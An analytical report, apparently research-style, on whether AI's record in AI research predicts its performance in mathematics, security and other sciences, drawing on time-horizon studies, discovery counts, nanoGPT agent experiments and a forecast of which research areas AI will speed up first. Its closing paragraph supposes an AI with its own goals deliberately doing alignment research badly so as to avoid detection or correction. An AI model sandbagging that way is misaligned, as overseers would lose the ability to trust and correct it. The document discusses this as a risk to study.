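The method failed worst when developers changed how they trained models. The first reasoning models of early 2025 were far better at mathematics than their predecessors, and the judge badly underestimated them. Its average squared error in mathematics was 6.20 for five reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for three other models from the same period. The judge made these errors even though it had mathematics solutions to work with, because the relationship it had learned from older models no longer held. A prediction of mathematical ability from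 ability in AI research would be at least as vulnerable. If a new training method improves models' ability in mathematics much more than in AI research, predictions based on past results will underestimate how good they are at mathematics.

### Different abilities within AI research

Skill at AI research is harder to use to predict skill in another field if it isn't a single ability. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents evidence that it isn't. The paper's system, Scientist World, turns published AI papers into tasks for agents. Other agents first reproduce a paper's method on a smaller scale, and the reproduced method's score becomes the one to beat. The first release contains 1,000 papers, and the researchers compared leading models on ten of them.

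Each model attempted the tasks in two modes. In "improve" mode it received the paper's method and tried to make it better, and in "innovate" mode it received only the problem and had to design its own method. Fable 5 ranked first at improving and second at innovating, behind Fable 5.1. Across all models, rank in one mode was only loosely related to rank in the other, and Lu and colleagues concluded that improving and innovating are related but distinct abilities.

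Chance could account for some of the difference. Lu and colleagues themselves note that a good idea can fail in a particular experiment while a simpler one happens to work. Random variation of this kind weakens the correlation between any two sets of scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the correlation between its results when researchers repeat it with similar tasks. If both modes had a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation between them would be only 0.6 even if they measured the same ability. With only ten tasks, reliability could easily be that low. The conclusion is still plausible because agents in other tests were much better at engineering than at judging results or inventing methods.

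The agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts in improve mode and 74% in innovate mode. Lu and colleagues describe this as surpassing human researchers, which seems to contradict InnovationEval, where no agent matched a published training method. But the agents worked directly on smaller versions of the experiments and could check their progress on half of the evaluation data, while the papers' authors designed their methods for full-size experiments and never attempted the smaller ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents are good at small, scored tasks than that they surpass the papers' authors at research.

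If an AI can be good at improving methods but bad at inventing them, a shortfall in AI research mainly predicts a shortfall in the same kind of work in other fields. Its failure to invent a training method would be some reason to expect it to fail at inventing a statistical method in economics, but little reason to expect it to fail at improving an existing one.

### What carries over from training

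How far AI lags behind in neglected fields depends partly on whether training it in coding and AI research also improves its work in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts disagree about whether recent gains in reasoning will generalize beyond mathematics and programming. Most of the evidence on reasoning techniques comes from those two fields, and the report calls for more tests in areas such as law and science.

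Lu and colleagues showed that training on some AI research problems can help with others. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of research ideas from Scientist World, then used reinforcement learning to reward ideas that had done well in experiments. To test it, they had the model propose ideas for ten papers it had not trained on, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the ideas. On a scale where 0 matches the paper and 100 is about the typical gain by the leading models, the median score rose from 41 before training to 84 after training on the examples and 106 after reinforcement learning.

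The small model had therefore learned something general about proposing ideas, not just solutions to particular problems. But all the papers were about AI, so the experiment can't show whether the same training would help a model propose experiments in chemistry. The experiment also tested ideas for tasks with a score, and the fixed implementer did the rest of the work.

### Learning in one science and working in another

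In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could transfer what they learned from practice between sciences, without changing the underlying language model. They gave four agent systems practice tasks in data analysis and modeling, and let them revise some combination of their stored notes, tools, instructions and code. Each system then attempted 20 new modeling tasks, five each in physics, chemistry, Earth and space sciences, and life sciences. Xu and colleagues compared each system's scores with its scores before practice.

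Pairing each of the four systems with each of six sets of practice tasks produced 24 experienced versions. Overall, these ranged from 3.34% worse to 2.62% better than the originals, and half were worse. Every version did worse than its original on at least eight of the 20 tasks.

In four of the six sets, the practice tasks came from a single science. The table averages the published results for these over the four systems:

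| Practice in | Change in physics | Change in chemistry | Change in Earth and space sciences | Change in life sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | +5.1% | −0.1% | −0.9% | −1.3% |
| Chemistry | +3.2% | −1.7% | −0.6% | −0.7% |
| Earth and space sciences | +2.3% | −3.5% | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| Life sciences | +0.4% | +0.4% | +1.3% | −1.2% |

Practice in the science being tested improved scores by about 0.6% on average, and practice in a different science by about 0.1%. Most of the individual changes are too small to interpret, since each is based on five tasks and scores varied between runs. The clearest pattern is that physics scores tended to rise whichever science the systems had practiced. Practice in chemistry raised EvoScientist's physics score by 7.28% but its chemistry score by only 0.21%.

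The case studies explain these results better than the averages do. While practicing chemistry, EvoScientist learned to check its models on data that resembled the final test. Two of the physics tasks required predictions beyond the range of the available data. For these, the system checked its models on data outside the range they were trained on, and it chose better ones. The lesson was not specific to chemistry and was useful wherever a task had the same structure.

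A sensible lesson from earlier tasks could also lower scores on new ones. Another system, HyperAgents, had learned to choose the simplest model when several did about equally well, because more complicated ones had done worse than expected in practice. One of the new tasks was to predict the flow of carbon dioxide at a site from the weather. With only three years of data, the comparison between models was very uncertain, and a model that ignored the weather counted as about equally good. The system submitted that model in two of three runs, and in the third it averaged that model with a better one. All three runs scored lower than the original system had.

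These results suggest that mostly general research methods carry over, and that they help only where the new problem resembles the old one in the relevant way. If the same holds for weaknesses, AI's failure to abandon bad approaches in open-ended AI research will reappear in any science that requires long projects without a score. It will matter much less where each attempt is short and gives a clear result. But Xu and colleagues used one fairly small language model and changed only what the agents had stored. Gains from training the model itself could carry over to a greater or lesser extent.

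### Comparing fields in human hours

The best evidence about a shared shortfall would measure AI against people in many fields on one scale. METR's time horizons come closest, because they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. They assumed that a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

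chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the researchers had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, they set β to 0.6, the average from METR's software tasks. With that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds at 50% of 100-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

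The leading models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons in the software and reasoning fields doubled every two to six months, while the corresponding measure for Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double.

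The similar horizons in software, mathematics and science are the best evidence here that AI that falls short in one of these fields also falls short in the others. In early 2025, a model that couldn't handle day-long software tasks probably couldn't handle day-long mathematics problems either. The short horizons for computer use also support a version of the ordering premise, since a science that requires people to click through specialized programs would have been harder for AI than one that requires only code. But METR had to estimate the human times for many of the benchmarks, and it pointed out that benchmarks tend to cover work that AI is relatively good at.

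Later estimates for a single model differ much more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours on unusual machine-learning tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 62 hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the same model a horizon of 3.4 hours on Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 9.3 hours. Taken at face value, the model's horizon was about 11 times as long in machine learning as in mathematics, which is the order the argument predicts.

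But this comparison is weak. A language model estimated the human times for the machine-learning tasks, and if its estimates were ten times too high, most of the gap would disappear. Of the 50 Project Euler problems covered, only three or four took people longer than the best models' horizons, so those horizons depend on very few hard problems.

Even accurate ratios between time horizons can be misleading about how far AI is behind in a field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between task lengths of two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours,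 though both are tenfold gains. If computer use follows the same curve, AI was less far behind there than a factor of 40 to 100 suggests, but nobody has shown that it does, and the curve's shape may vary by field.

Even within a single field, current tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which mostly come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), have a similar limit. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the institute could calculate time horizons only by limiting how much text the models could process. A research project takes weeks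 or months, so these tests can't show whether AI falls short at projects of that length in one field or in several.

Horizons can also miss ability that matters in research. OpenAI's model failed on most of the mathematical problems it attempted in October, which puts them beyond its horizon by the usual standard of 50% success, but it still produced hundreds of new results. An unreliable model can still reach human-level results in a field where someone can make thousands of attempts and quickly discard the failures, but not where every attempt is expensive or errors are hard to spot, as in much of AI research.

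## Why AI has advanced faster in some fields than in others

AI's record in one field is an unreliable guide to whether it is human-level in another, so it may be better to look at features of the fields themselves. AI seems to have advanced fastest where each attempt takes few resources and gives a clear result, and where many easy discoveries remained. These features explain the differences between security, mathematics and AI research better than the premise that AI that falls short at AI research also falls short at other research. However, much of the evidence consists of counts of public discoveries, which don't directly compare AI with people.

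### The pace of public discovery

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published on August 14, 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR mainly asked whether discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms had become more frequent since about January 2026, regardless of who got the credit. This approach avoids judging the importance of each announcement, but it can't separate AI's work from people's.

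The change was clearest in security. Reports of vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could exploit, rose sharply in every project METR examined. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, had 6 reports in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. The fourth column below assumes that reports continue at the same rate for the rest of the year.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 reports linked to AI |
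|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | About 11 times | 18 confirmed, 9 possible |
| cURL (a data-transfer tool) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | About 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | About 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | About 2.5 times | 26 |

For Firefox and Microsoft, the reports linked to AI are a small part of the increase. Some of the rest may come from people who used AI without mentioning it, or who worked harder at finding flaws for other reasons. The extra reports may also be less serious on average. In cURL, 12 of the 15 reports linked to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, according to one database, while newly reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. But attackers may take months to exploit a flaw,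 so the gap could narrow.

METR thought that mathematics had probably accelerated too, but found this harder to measure. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. The number of combinatorics preprints per month roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though not every preprint contains a discovery.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series of algorithm improvements. Two come from contests to train a model as quickly as possible, one for an image classifier and one for a small language model called nanoGPT. The rest track file compression, a chess engine, two measures of progress on a type of optimization problem, and the best proved limit on how fast a computer can multiply very large matrices.

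Some of these series could hardly have shown an effect of AI in 2026. The data for one optimization program ended with its 2025 release, and nobody had broken the compression record since October 2023. AI had contributed to records only in the two training contests. The finding is therefore good evidence that AI had not yet transformed public work on algorithms, but weak evidence that it was unable to do so.

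METR's *Notes* page, where it publishes such work, listed no update in mid-November, but two of the three findings are now out of date. AI has since settled the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, two of the six Millennium Prize Problems that METR counted as open, so "probably accelerated" now understates the change in mathematics.

The record for the nanoGPT speedrun has also fallen, from about 86 seconds in March 2026 to 6.7 seconds by October 28. The speedrun is a contest to train a model on eight H100s, as fast as possible, until its errors in predicting text fall to a set level. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method used for the 6.7-second record.

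The NanoGPT speedrun record had moved in bursts before, so a sudden drop doesn't show that AI caused it. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. A series like this can look flat shortly before a large improvement, so METR's seven flat series were never strong evidence of a lasting difference between fields.

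### Four possible explanations

METR suggested four reasons why discovery might have accelerated more in some fields than in others: spending, difficulty for AI, disclosure and data quality.

Spending on AI differs greatly between fields. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Prime Intellect ran one of the largest public attempts to have agents improve nanoGPT training, which used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At an assumed $3 per hour, that is $42,000, not counting the cost of the models. Anthropic's donation covers many programs, so the sums aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large could explain much of the gap between progress in security and progress in algorithms. If so, progress on algorithms has been slow largely because people chose to spend less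 on it, which makes it weak evidence about what AI can do.

The second explanation, difficulty for AI, probably matters too. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's own researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic had strong reasons to invest in both abilities. The gap between them is also a direct counterexample to the argument, at least for one part of security research.

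Finding vulnerabilities is largely a search through code. An experienced person saves time by recognizing which parts look suspicious. A model with somewhat worse judgment can make up for it by reading far more code, because following a false lead takes little effort. Judgment matters more in AI research, where testing an idea usually means training a model, which is expensive. The vulnerability counts don't measure the parts of security that are harder to automate, such as designing a system that attackers can't easily break into.

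The third explanation is that companies keep improvements in their training methods secret, whereas someone who finds a flaw in OpenSSL normally reports it so the developers can fix it. METR cites two efficiency gains that companies did announce. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one important operation by 23%, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI said that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had improved the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

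Secrecy is a poor explanation for slow progress in public contests. Anyone can enter the nanoGPT speedrun using a commercial model, and success brings attention. Secrecy could still matter indirectly, because companies limit how much some public models help with AI development and may keep their best methods out of contests. But it can't easily explain why the chess engine Stockfish improved by about 50 Elo points a year without any sign of speeding up, since nobody needs to hide a better chess engine to protect a lead in AI.

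The fourth explanation, that poor data can hide an acceleration, fits mathematics better than algorithms. METR had to use the years of cited papers to guess when people solved many of Paul Erdős's problems. In contrast, a tester plays every new version of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same old version, on the same machine. This is one of the best measurements in the note, and it shows no change in pace. Data problems could also have exaggerated the acceleration in security, if people now report minor flaws that they used to fix quietly.

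### Cheap checking

A popular explanation, closely related to difficulty, is that AI advances wherever people or programs can check answers quickly and reliably. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, made a strong version of this claim in March 2026 when describing autoresearch, a project in which agents run experiments on their own. He said that any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate "can be autoresearched by an agent swarm" (Fortune, 2026).

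Easy checking may help explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics, where software can check proofs, and in security, where a researcher can confirm a vulnerability by using it to break into a test system. The same checks can provide rewards during training, which is why developers can train models so effectively for this work.

Ease of checking doesn't explain progress in algorithms well. A speed record is easy to verify, but the seven series had not clearly accelerated by August. METR points out that when a single number measures progress in a field, it usually comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. This is true of most of the data in its note, so ease of checking can't explain why some of those series accelerated and others didn't.

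The explanation works better if it covers the resources needed for each attempt as well as those needed to verify the final answer. An agent looking for a better training method has to learn from hundreds of experiments, each of which takes chips and time and gives a slightly different result when repeated.

The rules that Prime Intellect used for a nanoGPT test show how much this matters. The target was a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28. To guard against luck, an agent had to train its model eight times and get an average below 3.27859, which a method that only just reached 3.28 would do about once in a thousand tries. The random error in an average of *n* runs shrinks in proportion to the square root of *n*:

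error in the average = variation between runs / √n

With only one run, the margin would therefore have to be √8, or about 2.8, times as large to give the same protection. A researcher needs four times as many runs to detect an improvement half as big. Most nanoGPT records since January 2025 cut the training time by less than 2%, so agents had to look for small gains among noisy results. A proof checker, by contrast, always returns the same result for the same proof.

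Clark's second condition is that a field has a learnable experiment loop, in which researchers can get efficiently from an idea to a result and back again. Clark wrote that AI should become good at research in such fields, and expected slower progress where experiments need laboratories or physical prototypes.

This condition is more useful than easy checking alone, but it risks being circular. If AI does badly in a field, a defender can always say that the loop wasn't learnable enough. To predict anything, the condition has to refer to things people can measure beforehand, such as how long an experiment takes, how much it costs and how much its results vary by chance. Even a good loop isn't sufficient for AI to speed up progress. Stockfish has one, since a program can play thousands of test games, but AI had made almost no difference to its progress by August. Perhaps nobody had spent much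 on trying, or perhaps human programmers had already made most of the easy improvements.

### What agents have done on nanoGPT

The nanoGPT speedrun is useful for comparing these explanations because its public history shows who improved what. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four ideas were shallow or moderate on METR's scale, which runs from adjusting a setting to a research breakthrough. But METR found them similar to other recent entries, and four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

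Agents have also beaten the human record on a different track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Entrants may change the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model after each step) and related settings, but not the model or its data. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 spent two weeks on this track and completed about 10,000 runs between them. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

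The improvement was only 2%, and it relied on methods that people had recently published in the contest. Prime Intellect also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or steer the agents away from a single method. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The agents were therefore better than people at combining and tuning known methods on this track, at least briefly, but not at inventing new ones.

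By August, newer models could get much further without seeing what people were doing. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts on the same track, without internet access. They started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, took nearly nine days and got down to 2,726 steps:

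share of the gap closed = (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%

Opus 5 came second with 53.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%.

These figures probably overstate how much the agents discovered. Every successful method resembled published work that the models could have read about in training. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued only the most promising, so luck contributed to the best results. It also mentions a test by the company Intology in which agents given 2.7 days recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

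Almost all of the models found the same good ideas, but the weaker ones discarded ideas after a single unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as a failure of the idea. The stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method. Fable 5 even tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together.

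Noisy experiments make AI research harder for agents, but the best models were already getting better at handling them by August. If this continues, agents could soon do as well at AI research as they do in fields with clearer results, and their record at AI research in early 2026 will be a poor guide to their later performance, even in AI research.

### Whether the easy gains had gone

An AI of moderate ability may find little left to discover in a field that people have already worked on intensively. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer describes a METR model in which research is like picking apples. A robot can pick every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but it can't reach the higher ones. Sending it out a second time doesn't double the harvest. According to the model, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to highly optimized algorithms worth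 about a week of skilled human work.

The number of discoveries AI makes in a field may depend on how many easy ones are left. Much of the world's software had probably never had a thorough security check, so AI could find many flaws quickly. Hundreds of people and agents had already worked on nanoGPT and similar problems, so fewer easy improvements probably remained. If so, an AI equally good at both kinds of work, relative to people, would produce a surge of discoveries in security and hardly any in nanoGPT training. The absence of a surge in a field is therefore weak evidence that AI falls short of people there.

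The history of nanoGPT partly supports this. METR found that people achieved most of the early gains by applying known methods, and that only one of the first 20 records was based on an idea that originated in the contest. From January 2025 to March 2026, a third of the records were. In another note from July, METR (2026) suggested that agents might solve many textbook or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use. That would also explain why agents often do well on newly built AI research tasks, whose solutions nobody has spent years optimizing.

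But the 6.7-second record shows that there were still large gains to be found. Brunborg noticed that the machine's ordinary processors sat mostly idle while the graphics chips trained the model, and used them to build a table of which tokens usually follow a given sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, making training about 6 times as fast, whereas all the earlier records since January 2025 had together made it about 5.4 times as fast.

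The method may not help much in training large models, and agents on the optimizer track couldn't have used it because the rules forbid changing the model or data. Still, entrants in the main contest, both human and AI, had spent many months finding improvements of a percent or two while a sixfold improvement was available. An agent can test a new idea on nanoGPT in under a minute of training, but the entrants didn't test this one because they hadn't thought of it.

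Easy checking explains only part of why AI has advanced faster in some fields than in others. It helps most where a long series of small improvements leads to the goal, or where a model can try thousands of problems and keep the successes. It helps less where progress depends on questioning a shared assumption, such as which processors to use.

### AI research as several fields

These differences also exist within AI research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by the feedback that researchers get:

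- In research that raises a number, such as training speed, a clear measurement shows whether a change has helped.
- In normal empirical science, experiments give useful feedback, but researchers have to decide what to measure and what the results mean. Finding out why a model sometimes deceives its users is work of this kind.
- In conceptual work, researchers mostly have to think. An example is deciding what it would take to justify trusting an AI that is more capable than the people overseeing it.

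Carlsmith expects the first kind to be easiest for AI and the last to be hardest. Conceptual work is hard for AI because a proof checker can't verify, for example, a philosophical argument about trust. The amount of thinking involved doesn't explain the difficulty, since proving theorems also consists mostly of thinking and is easier for AI.

A writer on AI safety has made a more detailed forecast of which areas of AI research will first get a tenfold speedup from AI. The writer scores ten areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors: the length of tasks, how far the work is engineering rather than insight, available data, quality of feedback, how little the area depends on computing power, the risk that a badly behaved AI would sabotage the work, and companies' incentives to automate it. Higher scores mean AI should speed up the area sooner. The overall score is a weighted average in which feedback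 and computing power together make up 58% of the weight.

Computing power affects how much extra AI labor would speed up an area more than it affects how well AI can do the work, so the last column recalculates the averages without computing power.

| Area | Feedback | Overall score | Score without computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolds | 7.50 | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 9.12 | 7.09 | 7.84 |
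| Creating and selecting training data | 6.00 | 6.22 | 7.18 |
| Post-training methods | 7.38 | 6.21 | 6.96 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 3.62 | 5.93 | 5.23 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI can do) | 4.38 | 5.78 | 4.82 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 3.88 | 5.53 | 4.57 |
| Pretraining algorithms | 7.50 | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to judge) | 3.88 | 4.76 | 3.94 |
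| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 4.04 | 1.60 |

When areas of AI research are ranked by how soon AI will be good at the work, all five that make AI more capable come above all five that make it safer. A ranking by how soon AI will speed up each area also has to account for computing power. Pretraining algorithms then fall below three areas of safety research, because testing those algorithms takes so many chips.

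The numbers are guesses that the forecaster spent about a week making, using personal judgments and ratings from three AI models. The forecaster considered the weights very uncertain. The numbers are useful mainly for showing how many kinds of work "AI research" covers. An AI could be excellent at building scaffolds, mediocre at inventing post-training methods and poor at alignment theory.

Anyone who uses AI's failure at AI research to predict failure in another field therefore has to specify which part of that research it failed at. If AI failed because it misread noisy experiments, that suggests trouble in other experimental sciences but not in mathematics. A failure in alignment theory gives little reason to expect failure at finding vulnerabilities, because the two kinds of work differ on almost every factor in the forecast.

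### Alignment research as a test case

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is a useful test of the argument. It uses many of the same tools as research on making AI more capable, and often the same models and staff, so if failure in one field ever predicts failure in another, it should do so here.

Many people expect AI to automate alignment research later than capabilities research. One reason is that researchers can't safely test alignment methods on the superhuman systems they are meant for. A method that works on today's models may fail on a more capable one, where a mistake could be disastrous. Another reason is that progress in alignment may depend more on new concepts and less on engineering. If alignment research needs everything that capabilities research needs and is also harder to check, an AI that can't do capabilities research is unlikely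 to be able to do alignment research.

Others reply that alignment research is much like other research, except that its final goal is exceptionally hard to check. Researchers can judge whether an alignment paper is technically correct, or whether other people build on it, about as well as they can in other sciences. Medicine has a similar problem, since nobody can train a model by waiting years to see whether each of its ideas cures Alzheimer's disease.

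Capabilities research is also harder to check than it looks. A benchmark score may rise because the developers trained on similar questions, and a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Deciding which metric to improve takes the same kind of judgment as conceptual work. On this view, companies will have to teach AI better judgment to fully automate capabilities research, which should also help with alignment.

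The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if AI became excellent at capabilities research. The reply implies that it would probably become good at alignment research soon afterwards, while people who think alignment is much harder to check would expect a longer delay. Both sides largely agree that an AI whose judgment is too poor for open-ended capabilities research will probably do badly at open-ended alignment research too, either because the two need the same judgment or because alignment needs more of it. This is one of the few cases in which poor performance at AI research is good evidence of poor performance at another kind of research.

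An AI that fails at a hard problem in capabilities research may still do well at an alignment problem whose solutions can be scored. For example, agents at Anthropic beat a human-designed method on the weak-supervision problem, which is part of alignment research.

Alignment research also carries a risk that matters much less in most fields. An AI with its own goals might deliberately do the research badly, because success would make such an AI easier to detect or correct. It could produce poor alignment research despite having the necessary ability and an excellent record in capabilities research. In that case, neither its record in AI research nor the features of the field would show how able it is.
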